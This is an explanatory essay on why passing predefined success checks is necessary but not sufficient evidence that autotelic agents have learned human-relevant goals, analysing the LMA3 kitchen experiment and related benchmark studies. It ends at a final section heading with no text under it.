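# Why passing predefined success checks is necessary but not sufficient for learning human-relevant goals

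## Agents that choose their own goals, and how they are tested

An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end or goal) is a learning program that generates, selects and practises its own goals instead of working through a list from its designers. Researchers build such agents because they want machines that keep acquiring skills, as children do, without an engineer specifying each one. But they usually test the agents with an older method, in which someone writes down goals in advance, programs a success check for each, and counts how many the agent can reach. A success check is a fixed rule that decides, from a record of behaviour, whether the agent reached the goal. It is unclear how much this count shows about whether an agent has found goals that matter to people.

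### What a goal is in reinforcement learning

Autotelic agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state *s* of its environment and takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss in chess. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives late rewards less weight than early ones.

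An agent with a single reward function has only one thing to learn, so a separate notion of a goal is needed only when an agent has many things to learn and must tell them apart. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal, such as a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence, and R is a reward function that measures progress towards it. The agent needs both parts, because it cannot learn from the words "slice the potato" without a way to tell a sliced potato from a whole one, and without a description it cannot represent which of its goals it is pursuing.

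For a target position in a maze, R can simply be 1 when the agent comes within some small distance of the target and 0 otherwise. For a goal stated in words, R is a yes-or-no classifier. Some goals also depend on earlier events. If the goal is to open the yellow door after opening a purple one, a snapshot with both doors open doesn't show which opened first, so R has to use the whole trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions in one attempt: τ = (s₀, a₀, …, s_T, a_T). Work on language-model agents now often starts from this form. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines R(τ, g) ∈ {0, 1}, with 1 for success. A success check is a function of this kind that someone chose before the test began.

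Training a separate policy for every goal would be wasteful, since opening a fridge and opening a cupboard have much in common. Researchers usually train a goal-conditioned policy instead, a single network that takes both the current state and the description z as input. In the same kitchen, it goes to the fridge or the knife depending on the description. Colas and colleagues trace the idea to Kaelbling (1993) and credit Schaul and colleagues (2015) with showing that one network can transfer what it learns between goals, including to goals it has never practised.

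A second technique, relabeling, lets the agent learn more from each attempt. If the agent tries to slice a potato but only manages to open the fridge, it can store the trajectory as a demonstration of "open the fridge." This greatly reduces the practice it needs. But any trajectory fits many descriptions, and whatever chooses among them affects what the agent goes on to learn.

### When the agent makes up the goals

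In ordinary multi-goal learning, engineers supply both the goal descriptions and the reward functions. Autotelic agents take over some of that work, though how much varies considerably. The survey uses "autotelic" for any system that selects its own goals, even from a predefined list.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of an agent that chooses which existing goals to practise but adds none of its own. The agent, a small language model, was trained in Little-Zoo, a text world in which it picks up objects and grows plants and animals. It chose goals by estimating where its competence was changing fastest. Choosing well was an achievement, because four-fifths of the 25,000 goals in the main training experiment were impossible in the scene at hand. Each goal combined an instruction and a starting scene that the designers had provided for, and a built-in yes-or-no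 function judged success.

Inventing goals is harder. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) write in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* that most autotelic agents until then pursued very concrete goals, such as making their visual input match a particular image, and that these goals tended to resemble effects the agents had already produced. An agent that can use language is less restricted, because it can recombine words to describe something it has never done.

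A year later, much of the same group built LMA3, an agent described in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023). A pretrained language model proposes the agent's goals, relabels its trajectories and judges whether it succeeded, so no engineer writes a goal or a reward function. In a simulated kitchen, the agent came to pursue goals such as refrigerating the yellow apple, or tidying up by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer. In principle, its goals can include anything that language can express.

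People mostly get their goals from other people (the paper's examples include finishing college and playing the piano), so an agent that learns in isolation has no particular reason to arrive at goals that people care about. The paper therefore uses a language model trained on a vast amount of human text as a crude substitute for the missing culture, in the hope that the agent's goals will be what it calls "human-relevant".

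### Why there is no objective test set

Evaluation is usually the easy part of reinforcement learning, because the designers wrote the reward function and can measure how much reward the agent earns. This doesn't work for autotelic agents, which choose their own goals. In their survey, Colas and colleagues write that the space of possible behaviours may soon become too large for the experimenter to examine fully, which they consider perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents. One agent may specialise in cooking and another in rearranging the furniture, and neither has failed at anything it was asked to do. In the LMA3 paper, Colas and colleagues write that there is no objective set of goals such agents should learn, and so "no objective evaluation set".

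The survey suggests that people interact with a trained agent, set it goals and explore the breadth and depth of its abilities. The results would be subjective, but the survey considers some subjectivity appropriate because open-ended systems are meant to produce things that people find interesting. It also acknowledges that science needs more objective measures so that researchers can compare methods and track progress.

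Hand-written checks meet that need with little effort. Gaven and colleagues tested their agent every 5,000 episodes during 500,000 episodes of training, each time on 64 goals from each category, and repeated the run with eight random seeds. With four categories of achievable goals, that comes to roughly 200,000 verdicts for each training method they compared. A programmed rule can produce each verdict immediately and by the same standard, which no panel of people could do. Researchers probably also use these checks out of habit. Artificial agents are normally designed and evaluated against outside objectives, as Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is this machine playing?*, and the tools for doing so already exist.

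So researchers also write checks for autotelic agents, knowing that they are the ones choosing the goals to test. The survey acknowledges that a held-out set of target goals is biased towards what the experimenter considers relevant. For LMA3, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 kitchen goals by hand and described success on them as a "minimal requirement". An agent should meet it, but meeting it does not by itself show that the agent has learned human-relevant goals.

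### Two readings of "human-relevant"

The wider claim is that the agent learns human-relevant goals. "Human-relevant" can be read descriptively, as what people usually care about, or evaluatively, as what is worth caring about. The LMA3 paper mostly refers to skills that humans care about, which suggests the descriptive reading. A language model is well suited to that reading because text records what people are interested in.

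An advantage of the descriptive reading is that researchers can measure which goals people choose. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of five language models with those of 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Each of six potions had a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients, and on every turn the player first decided which potion to attempt. Players earned nothing extra for learning the recipes. Most of the models went back to the same potion more often than people did, and several favoured the easy ones. The study provides direct evidence about which goals people select, though the participants were university students choosing among six potions.

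In the same experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its choices less evenly over the potions than people did, yet it scored almost perfectly on a surprise test of the recipes at the end, while people averaged 64%. Its pattern of choice was a defect if the standard is resemblance to people, but it is hard to see what was wrong with it if the standard is what a player could learn. Molinaro and colleagues remark that matching human goal selection is "not always desirable".

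The same gap appears elsewhere in AI under other names. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) notes that most widely deployed AI systems rest on a stated or unstated assumption that behaviour in line with human preferences will also be in line with human values. Colas and colleagues (2022) give a historical example against the equivalent assumption about goals. Cultural support for the geocentric model delayed acceptance of the heliocentric one, and an agent that learns from human culture what is promising may similarly give up on good avenues.

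Philosophers have treated what people care about and what is worth caring about as distinct but connected questions. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), Harry Frankfurt treats caring as its own subject of inquiry and sees a close connection between what a person cares about and what that person will think it best to do. If he is right, the answers to the two questions should agree much of the time, because people do not generally regard their own concerns as worthless, though they can be mistaken about what is worth caring about. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2009) argues that anyone who wants to keep talking about meaning in people's lives must accept some objectivity about value. She uses everyday examples, such as staying up all night to sew a daughter's Halloween costume, and holds that neither self-interest nor morality explains such acts well. This suggests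 that a list of goals worth having should include more than useful and virtuous ones.

### Three sets and three scores

Three sets of goals make the question about testing precise. Let C be the goals with predefined checks, V the goals worth having in the agent's environment, and L the goals the agent has learned. V follows the evaluative reading; someone who prefers the descriptive one can put the goals people usually care about in its place, and the arithmetic stays the same. With |X| for the number of goals in a set X and ∩ for the goals two sets share, the scores are:

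- check score = |L ∩ C| / |C|, the share of predefined checks the agent passes;
- precision = |L ∩ V| / |L|, the share of learned goals that are worth having;
- recall = |L ∩ V| / |V|, the share of goals worth having that the agent learned.

Only C is available as a list. A workable rule for L is to include a goal if the agent represents it and can reach it reliably; Gaven and colleagues, for instance, count a goal as mastered above a 90% success rate. Even so, "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" may be one goal or two, and precision changes depending on how they are counted. More fundamentally, there is not yet an established method for reliably attributing goals to an agent, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. V is even harder to determine because it requires judging the value of every goal the environment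 allows.

Suppose, as a toy example, that an environment offers exactly 100 goals worth having, and its designers have written checks for 10 of them. It also offers any number of pointless goals, such as putting an apple down exactly three steps after picking it up, which serve no purpose that people recognise, including play and learning. Three agents train there, and all of them learn the 10 checked goals. The narrow agent learns nothing else, the broad agent also learns the other 90 valuable goals, and the cluttered agent also learns 90 pointless ones.

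| Agent | Goals learned | Check score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 checked | 10/10 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Broad | 10 checked, 90 valuable | 10/10 = 100% | 100/100 = 100% | 100/100 = 100% |
| Cluttered | 10 checked, 90 pointless | 10/10 = 100% | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |

All three agents get the same check score because L enters the formula only through its overlap with C. Learning goals outside C changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the score doesn't reward the broad agent for its 90 extra valuable goals or penalize the cluttered agent for its 90 pointless ones.

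Whether passing predefined success checks is necessary for learning human-relevant goals depends on the contents of C. If all 10 checked goals are worth having, an agent that fails some of them has missed part of V, so its recall must be below 100%. If some of the 10 were poor choices, failing those proves much less. The argument that passing is not sufficient rests on the table. A defender of the check score could fairly reply that the table shows only that a cluttered agent is possible, not that anyone has built one. An agent that reached all 10 goals without ever seeing the list might well have learned many of the other 90 on the way.

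## The kitchen experiment with 69 predefined goals

The phrase "minimal requirement" comes from the LMA3 experiment, which Colas and colleagues presented at the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents in August 2023. How much they conceded by using it depends on how the agent learned and on when they counted a goal as reached. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT, in every language-model role. A current model would probably have lower error rates, but the logic of the test does not depend on the model.

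### A kitchen that never changes

LMA3 learned in CookingWorld, a text game. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks a command such as "slice potato", and the game returns a sentence describing the result. The kitchen has seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients, including potatoes, apples and parsley. Each episode lasts 25 steps. The game has 143 possible commands, but only about 30 to 50 are available at any moment. For example, the agent cannot cut anything until it has found and picked up the knife. The game gives the agent no goals or points.

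Every episode begins in the same kitchen, where the same command always has the same effect. Colas and colleagues chose this for two reasons. First, the language model needs some information about what the kitchen contains to propose feasible goals, and it gets this from the record of an earlier episode. Second, a fixed kitchen allows a very simple learning method that needs few episodes, which mattered because every episode required paid calls to the language model. The experiments still took 550,000 calls and cost about $4,400, with a single run of 10,000 episodes costing about $240. Colas and colleagues estimate that training a neural network that can handle complex worlds would take about a hundred times as many episodes and cost more than $20,000 a run. They accepted that the agent's skills would not generalise, because they were studying where goals come from, not how robustly an agent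 can carry them out.

### One training cycle

A cycle begins with the choice of a goal. In the first episode, the agent has no goal and acts at random. For about the next 4,000 episodes, it draws a goal at random from those it has already reached, which keeps it on simple goals at first. After that, the language model generates the goals. It receives the record of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has reached before, and must propose a new, interesting or creative goal that can be achieved by combining two to four goals from the list. For example, it proposed a meal of fried potato and roasted apple on a dining chair, which required the agent to fry the potato, cook the apple in the oven and place both on the chair.

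For each subgoal, the agent has a stored sequence of commands that worked before, and it begins its attempt by playing these sequences back one after another. It has a 20% chance of breaking off the last sequence at a random point. It fills the rest of the episode with random commands, favouring those it has rarely used. New behaviour comes from these recombinations and random commands.

When the episode ends, the language model acts as the relabeler. It reads the whole record and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which the agent achieved each. It gives no special status to the goal the agent was pursuing.

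The relabeler's choice of goals depends heavily on its instructions. Colas and colleagues told it to list the most "interesting, impressive, novel or creative" goals and showed it two worked examples. In one, a player slices an orange bell pepper, roasts an onion, fries a carrot, roasts the pepper and walks into a corridor with an empty key holder. In the plain version of the prompt, the example answers include "roast a white onion" and "go to the corridor". In the version for the full LMA3, they include "slice and cook an orange ingredient", "use the oven for the second time" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". Only the answers differ between the two versions. The two examples contain 11 of the more elaborate answers, which the researchers collectively call human advice.

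Language models sometimes describe events that never happened, so the same underlying model also serves as the reward function and checks the relabeler's descriptions. It rereads the record and gives a yes or no for the main goal, each subgoal and each description.

Finally, for each goal that the relabeler has described, the agent stores the commands from the start of the episode up to the step that completed the goal, filed under that description. If the description already has an entry, the agent keeps the shorter sequence. The resulting dictionary, which pairs phrases with lists of commands, would be of little use in a rearranged kitchen, and this limits what a high score can show about the agent's skills.

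### Where the 69 test goals came from

Colas and colleagues wrote the test goals by hand, pairing each type of action in the game with every object it suits, such as slicing with ingredients and opening with containers. The resulting goals include "slice a yellow potato", "pick up the knife" and "open the fridge". Each ingredient has several cooking goals because the game distinguishes cooking methods by appliance. *PDDLEGO* (2024) reproduces the rules of a related Cooking World game, in which an oven roasts, a stove fries, and a toaster or barbecue grills.

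The remaining goal, the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook, is much longer than the others. The agent has to pick up cilantro and parsley from the fridge, open the cupboard, take the knife, slice the parsley, prepare the meal and eat it.

Set C above consists of these 69 goals, each with its own programmed success check. The researchers describe the goals as human-relevant, which is easy to accept for many of them, since people do slice potatoes and open fridges. But the researchers made the list by combining verbs with nouns. This method covers the game's basic interactions thoroughly, but it doesn't require anyone to ask whether a person would want a particular combination. It also leaves out nearly every goal that takes several actions together, such as "cook two red ingredients" or tidying up.

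LMA3 had no access to the list or the checks during training, but some examples in its prompts were fairly close to the listed goals. The plain version of the relabeler's prompt gives "cut a yellow potato" as a model answer, and LMA3's kitchen contains a yellow potato. The example shows what a goal might look like but not how to reach it, so it would be a stretch to call this cheating. Still, the prompt steered the relabeler towards the kind of short verb-and-object phrase that makes up most of the test list.

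For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional agent directly on the 69 goals. Its reward functions were the programmed checks, and it had an "oracle" relabeler, a program that reliably detects when the agent reaches any of the 69 goals. The agent chose its practice goals at random from the ones it had already reached.

### The scores

The study also includes three ablations of LMA3, which are versions with components removed to find out what those components contribute. One version lacked the human advice. Another lacked both the advice and the goal generator, so it kept drawing from old goals throughout training. In the third, the language model had neither the advice nor the instruction to reason step by step before answering. The researchers ran every agent five times.

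During training, most versions of LMA3 learned to reach a large fraction of the 69 goals. The near-perfect scores came from an extra step after training, in which Colas and colleagues used the oracle relabeler to search the agents' stored command sequences for any that achieved a test goal. This step correctly labeled things the agents had already done and involved no new actions in the kitchen. The table gives the mean score after this step, with the standard deviation over the five runs, alongside the findings on the variety of each agent's goals.

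| Agent | Score on the 69 goals | Diversity of the goals it found |
|---|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 0.98 ± 0.020 | Highest |
| LMA3 without human advice | 0.99 ± 0.007 | Lower than full LMA3 |
| LMA3 without advice or goal generator | 0.98 ± 0.000 | Slightly lower than without advice alone |
| LMA3 without advice or step-by-step reasoning | 0.96 ± 0.007 | Far lower than without advice alone |
| Agent trained on the 69 goals | 1.00 ± 0.005 | Low, and limited to the 69 |

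The researchers conclude from the jump in scores that LMA3 does reach the test goals but sometimes fails to label them, because the relabeler describes something else in the record instead. For example, the agent might slice the potato but have no goal stored under that name. A missed test goal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent failed to carry it out.

The corrected scores are more generous than the scores during training because they count a goal as achieved if a sequence that achieves it exists anywhere in the agent's memory, whatever the agent had stored it under. A run of 10,000 episodes with 25 steps each comes to 250,000 commands, an average of more than 1,700 for each command in the game. An agent that acts so often in a fixed kitchen, with a preference for rare commands, will probably open every container and cut most of the ingredients at some point, whatever it is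 trying to do. The version without a goal generator did just as well as the full one. None of the comparison agents acts only at random. Including one and searching its records in the same way would have shown how much of the 0.98 comes from exploration alone.

The average also hides failures on the hardest goal, the recipe, which is the only one on the list that takes a long chain of different steps. After the extra step, only two of the five runs of the full LMA3 could complete it, along with three of the five runs without human advice. The recipe counts for one check in 69, the same as opening the fridge, so a run that failed only the recipe would score 68/69, or 98.6%. A score of 0.98 is therefore possible without completing the recipe.

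### The highest score and the fewest goals

The agent at the bottom of the table has the best score and the least diverse goals. Neither result is surprising, because it trained on the same goals that made up the test and had no way to represent a 70th. This agent was narrow by design, so the comparison doesn't show that training on a list makes agents narrow.

Someone who saw only the middle column would choose the agent trained on the list, because it scores 0.02 higher. They would have no way of knowing that the agent in the top row had also learned to refrigerate apples and put the knife away. These two real agents roughly match the hypothetical narrow and broad agents in the earlier toy example.

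The reduced versions of LMA3 provide a less contrived comparison, since none of them had access to the list. Human advice brought a lasting increase in the variety of goals, yet the version without it scored 0.99, against 0.98 for the full agent, a gap smaller than the spread between the full agent's runs. Removing step-by-step reasoning reduced diversity dramatically and also lowered the score, from 0.99 to 0.96, or about two goals out of 69. The score is therefore at least slightly sensitive to what makes an agent's goals varied, but every version scored so close to the maximum that there was very little room for differences to show.

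### Nine thousand descriptions

LMA3 found around 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes, about 130 times the number of goals on the test list. Many of them go beyond the game's vocabulary. Colas and colleagues give examples that refer to categories ("put a yellow ingredient in the kitchen cupboard"), combine several actions, or use more abstract verbs ("wield the knife", "waste food"). Another example is "pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher". They offer these as evidence of variety and abstraction, but "waste food" and the dishwasher goal show that varied goals aren't necessarily valuable.

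*Imagine*, an older agent by some of the same researchers, shows why the language model was necessary for this. It generates goals by recombining the words of goals it already has. From "cut the apple", "pick the apple" and "cut the parsley", it could produce "pick up the parsley". But the 69 goals in this kitchen already pair every verb with all the suitable nouns. The researchers argue that every recombination would either be on that list or make no sense, like "open the parsley", so *Imagine* would have no new meaningful goals to discover.

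However, many of the 9,000 descriptions are probably paraphrases of one another, so the number of distinct goals is likely much smaller. Every new wording gets its own entry in the dictionary. In a single plan for rearranging the kitchen, the language model wrote "pick up" for the apple and "take" for the potato, and called the same piece of furniture a "kitchen cabinet" in one line and a "cupboard" in the next. The researchers also ran the relabeler at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's wording more random. They acknowledge that different verbs can refer to similar behaviour but do not estimate how many of the 9,000 descriptions this accounts for.

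Some of the goals counted are probably distinct rather than paraphrases of one another. The game's 143 commands can form more than 20,000 ordered pairs, and although many of those pairs are impossible or dull, goals that combine several actions could run into the thousands without any synonyms. The researchers also looked at what they call unique goals, which were discovered in only one run across all agents. The full LMA3 found more of these than the other agents, both in number and as a share of its goals. The researchers then placed every description in a space where sentences of similar meaning lie close together, and measured how far each unique goal lay from its nearest neighbour. A paraphrase should have a very close neighbour, but LMA3's unique goals were further from their neighbours on average than those of the other agents, so rewording is unlikely to account for its whole advantage.

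It is harder to tell how much of the variety lies in what the agent does, because human advice changed only the model answers in the relabeler's prompt. Those answers contain conjunctions, repetitions and category words, and the researchers measured the increase in abstraction by looking for the same kinds of words: "and", "two", "several times", "ingredients", "container". Conjunctions and repetitions clearly increased, while the increase in category words was significant but small. Some of this must be the relabeler imitating its examples. For the same slicing and frying, it now writes "roast an onion and a bell pepper and fry carrots" where it used to write three shorter phrases. The new description may still be useful, because the agent can practise it and build on it later, but it does not by itself give the agent a new ability.

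The goal generator increased diversity only slightly. The complex goals it proposed were all variations on preparing a recipe, such as a vegetarian or colourful one. The researchers attributed this to the environment, a single kitchen with a few ingredients, and they expect the complexity of the environment to become the main bottleneck as agents improve.

### How often the language model misjudged success

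The thousands of other goals had no predefined checks, so the language model itself judged whether each one had been achieved. Colas and colleagues compared these yes-or-no judgments with human labels on 100 trajectories, 56 of them successes and 44 failures. The model wrongly rejected 9% of the successes (about five) and wrongly accepted 9% of the failures (about four). With so few cases, either true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to about 20%.

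Errors of this size limit what the agent's self-assessment can show. The researchers estimated each agent's mastery of its own goals by drawing samples of 200 and having the language model judge the attempts. Suppose an agent really reaches a share *p* of its goals and the 9% error rates hold for them. The measured success rate is then 0.91*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*), or 0.09 + 0.82*p*. An agent that reached every goal would appear to reach 91% of them, and one that reached none would appear to reach 9%.

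The agent can also learn from the relabeler's mistakes. In one worked example in the relabeler's prompt, the player takes a potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, yet the model answer gives step 84 for "cut a yellow potato". An agent that stored the commands up to step 84 would have an entry for cutting potatoes that ends with picking one up. The rule of keeping the shorter sequence would then preserve the error, because a correct sequence for the same description needs at least one more command. It isn't known how often this happened in training, but always keeping the shorter of two sequences will tend to select those that end too early, unless something else filters them out.

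This is why the 69 checks were useful despite being narrow. They were the only part of the evaluation in which a program, rather than the language model, determined whether the agent had succeeded. In a later paper, *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, a language model generates goals as code for reward functions, so a program checks success even on goals that no engineer listed in advance. The program applies the same test every time, but that test can still misrepresent what the goal required.

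### What the researchers claimed for the test

Colas and colleagues apply the words "minimal requirement" to the question of whether LMA3 can learn to master *some* of the goals people care about in this world without predefined representations of them. The word "some" makes this a modest claim, and the results support it well. Even before the oracle relabeler was used, most versions had reached a large fraction of the goals on the list without being told what was on it. The researchers word their first conclusion just as carefully, writing that the goal representations of language models "may support" the autonomous learning of skills that people care about.

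The paper uses stronger wording after the corrected scores, saying they confirm that LMA3 can learn human-relevant goals "completely autonomously". This is fair if it still means some such goals, although the corrected scores relied on 69 hand-written programs that LMA3 did not have. The claim would go well beyond the evidence if it meant everything the agent learned, because the checks never covered the other descriptions in its dictionary.

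The researchers do not present the test as a full evaluation, and they leave open how to assess agents that imagine their own goals. They measured diversity by the first word of each description, as a proxy for the type of interaction. They suggest that future studies could also measure how much the descriptions vary in meaning and how widely the agent explores, and could have people rate the creativity, abstraction and complexity of the skills it has mastered. They think that finding out whether those skills are relevant to humans could require people to test the agent interactively, following a standardized protocol.

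## When failing a check counts against an agent

Calling the 69 kitchen goals a minimal requirement implies that an agent that fails them has fallen short. Which standard it has missed depends on how much it is supposed to have learned and whether the test was fair.

### What follows from a failed check

Suppose every checked goal is worth having (C ⊆ V). An agent that has learned every goal worth having (V ⊆ L) has then learned every checked goal (C ⊆ L), so its check score must be 100%. A score below 100% therefore proves that the agent is missing at least one goal worth having.

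The check score counts the checked goals that the agent has learned, but a real test counts the checks that it passes. The two counts match only if the agent has a fair chance to show what it can do and the checks are valid, which here means that they never reject a real success. A valid check might also accept some failures. That would make the test easier, but an agent that had learned every goal would still pass.

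Even under these assumptions, a failed check proves little. An agent that fails *k* checks has a recall of at most 1 − *k*/|V|. In the toy environment with 100 valuable goals, an agent that fails one check can still have 99% recall, and one that fails all 10 can still have 90%. Failed checks don't limit precision at all, because an agent that fails every check may still have learned only valuable goals.

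Passing the checks is not strictly necessary for the more modest claim that Colas and colleagues tested, that the agent learns *some* valuable goals. That claim holds if L and V share even one goal, whether or not it is on the list. In practice, though, it is hard to imagine an agent in this kitchen that learns valuable goals and scores zero. To refrigerate an apple, for example, it has to pick up the apple and open the fridge, and the list covers both kinds of action.

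### When the fault is in the test

Some checks reject real successes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited three collections of simulated tasks for robot arms and found 21 defects of this kind. In one case, a robot put a stapler on a mat as instructed and let go, but the check recorded a failure because the stapler lay 5 degrees off an angle that the instruction never mentioned. When the researchers dropped this condition, one robot model went from no recorded successes on the task to succeeding in most of its attempts. They identified such cases by repairing the checks and scoring the same attempts again, so any change in the verdict was due to a fault in the original check.

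Most recorded failures are probably real. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop software, and judged 122 to be genuine. In 16 cases the check had rejected a real success, in 7 the task was broken, and in 5 the evidence was unclear. But the errors varied by benchmark. One had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 attempts, while another had no wrong verdicts in 24, so the average is a poor guide to how reliable any particular list of checks is.

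Failures caused by hidden thresholds are harder to classify. *OpenRUA* (2026) attributes 79 of 413 failed robot episodes to a success criterion that the instruction did not state. In 14 of these, the robot pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the check required more than 140 mm. Most people would probably call a drawer open at 136 mm, though 62 mm is more debatable. Telling the agent the threshold and letting it try again would show whether it can open the drawer that far. Autotelic agents are especially exposed to this problem because they train without even an instruction.

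An agent may also have the skill but fail to connect it with the tester's wording, which is why oracle relabeling helped the kitchen agents. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found an extreme example in π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

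Researchers can test for this by trying other wordings. For a related model, Watts and Cui generated 16 rephrasings of each task in each of three rounds and kept the one that worked best. Because a phrase could have won by luck, they tested the winners again, including on object layouts not used in the selection. With the best wording, the gap between tasks with familiar and unfamiliar nouns shrank from 21 percentage points to 3. Researchers can also test changes inside the model. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), replacing a single internal feature raised success on paraphrased instructions from 60% to 96%, so the model had kept the information about the task but had not used it properly. Such a failure doesn't show that the robot lacks the skill, though it still matters to someone who wants to direct the robot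 in ordinary language.

Failure doesn't count against an agent that had no opportunity to succeed. Dong and colleagues describe a task that asked for a computer's battery level on a virtual machine with no battery data. A restaurant search ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. A tester can detect such cases by having a capable person or program attempt the task from the same starting point. But an agent can also make a task impossible. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) mentions a mining game in which an agent can destroy the gold it is supposed to uncover. That failure counts against the agent because the task was possible when it started.

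Whether a failed check counts against an autotelic agent also depends on whether the agent had the opportunity to learn. An agent that trained in a kitchen without parsley has had no chance to practise slicing it. Letting it practise in a kitchen with parsley would show whether it can learn to.

### When the agent learned something else

An autotelic agent may fail a check because it spent its time on other valuable goals. Cloos and colleagues left 13 agents, each driven by a language model, on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task. Agent 12 spent most of its time arranging blocks into pictures, including a butterfly and a sailboat. It never stood on a raised platform, so it would fail any test of climbing.

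When Cloos and colleagues later gave the agents specific goals and an hour to work on each, agent 12 still didn't climb onto a platform. It had never recorded how to jump while moving. A failed climbing check would therefore reveal a real gap in what it had learned, but would not show that the agent's other goals were worthless. To tell a specialist from a poor learner, a tester has to find out what else the agent can do and how quickly it learns the missing skill with practice.

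Experience can also make an agent worse. Two experienced agents built lower towers than any novice. Another weak builder, agent 7, had written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them. The claim was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers erased it. The low score fairly counted against agent 7, since the agent had drawn the wrong lesson from experience.

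Finally, the goal being checked may not be worth learning. The kitchen list includes "go to the kitchen", although every episode starts there. It also treats cutting, chopping and slicing the red apple as three separate goals, and an agent that can do one of them loses little by missing the other two. Testers can ask people who haven't seen the results which goals they would want an agent to learn, then recalculate the score using only those goals.

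### When a low score is strong evidence

How strongly a failed check counts against an agent depends on how many times more likely a poor learner is to fail it than a good one. As an invented example, suppose a good learner, with a broad and useful set of goals, has a 2% chance of failing to open the fridge, perhaps because of a fault in the test, while a poor learner has a 40% chance. A failure then multiplies the odds that the agent is a poor learner by 20. For an obscure goal that the good learner misses 60% of the time and the poor one 90% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

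Opening the fridge is a good check because people do it constantly, so it is almost certainly worth learning. It also takes a single command, so even a specialist could learn it and lose almost no time for other goals. Many other goals depend on it, including the recipe, which needs cilantro and parsley from the fridge. An agent that still can't open the fridge after 10,000 episodes in this kitchen has probably missed many goals that aren't on the list.

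The island study gives direct evidence of how widely a missing prerequisite can affect an agent's performance. The island has 12 blocks at the start of each session, enough for two towers of five blocks. To build more, an agent has to create extra blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When Cloos and colleagues erased this technique from one agent's memory, it built two towers on average instead of six, but its scores on three other goals did not change. A failed check on rock-throwing would therefore be a reason to expect an agent to build fewer towers, but not to expect it to do worse on those other goals.

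Several failures are stronger evidence than one, but only if they have separate causes. If an agent doesn't recognise the word "dice", it may fail every dicing goal on the list for the same uninformative reason. It also matters how the checked goals were chosen. If the 10 checked goals in the toy environment were a random sample of the 100 valuable ones, an agent that had learned half of the 100 would fail all 10 checks less than once in 1,000 tests, so a score of zero would be strong evidence of low recall. But drawing such a sample requires a list of all the valuable goals, which researchers don't have.

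### Every check, most checks or a few

A tester also has to decide how many passes are enough. Requiring every check matches the strict argument, but it makes the result very sensitive to small faults in the checks. If each of the 69 kitchen checks independently rejected 1% of real successes, an agent that had learned all 69 goals would have only about a 50% chance (0.99⁶⁹) of passing every check. With a threshold of 90%, the agent would need 63 passes and would almost never fall short, but a threshold treats all the goals as interchangeable.

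The five runs of the full LMA3 show how much the choice matters. The table uses their scores after oracle relabeling, which average 0.98 with a spread of ± 0.02, so none of the five can have scored below 0.90.

| Standard | Runs that meet it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | At most 2 of 5 | One faulty check can fail a good agent |
| Pass at least 90% of checks | 5 of 5 | An agent can miss the most important goal |
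| Pass one essential check, the recipe | 2 of 5 | The result depends on which goal the tester calls essential |

If the tester chose opening the fridge as the essential check instead, more of the runs would probably pass.

An evaluation can combine a threshold with essential checks. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for web applications written by coding agents. A core task passes only if the application meets all of the task's mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall, and the application passes only if it runs and every core task passes. Across five models, the average task score was 87.69%, but only 51.52% of the applications passed. On a separate set of problems, almost a third of the runs that failed had an average task score of at least 90%. The benchmark scores individual applications, so its percentages don't carry over to an agent's set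 of goals, but the same rule could be used there.

A small set of essential checks seems the fairest minimal requirement for agents that choose their own goals, because it leaves them free to specialise in other things. But each check needs a careful audit, since one faulty check can make a good agent fail. A tester who isn't confident in the individual checks would do better with a longer list and a threshold for how many an agent must pass.

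### The sense in which passing is necessary

A failed check shows that an agent has not learned all the goals worth having, provided that every checked goal is worth having, no check rejects a real success, and the agent has a fair chance to succeed under wording it understands. The agent may still have learned some of those goals. A failed check is evidence, but not proof, against an intermediate claim, such as that the agent has learned most of the goals people would want it to have.

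## What a full score allows one to infer

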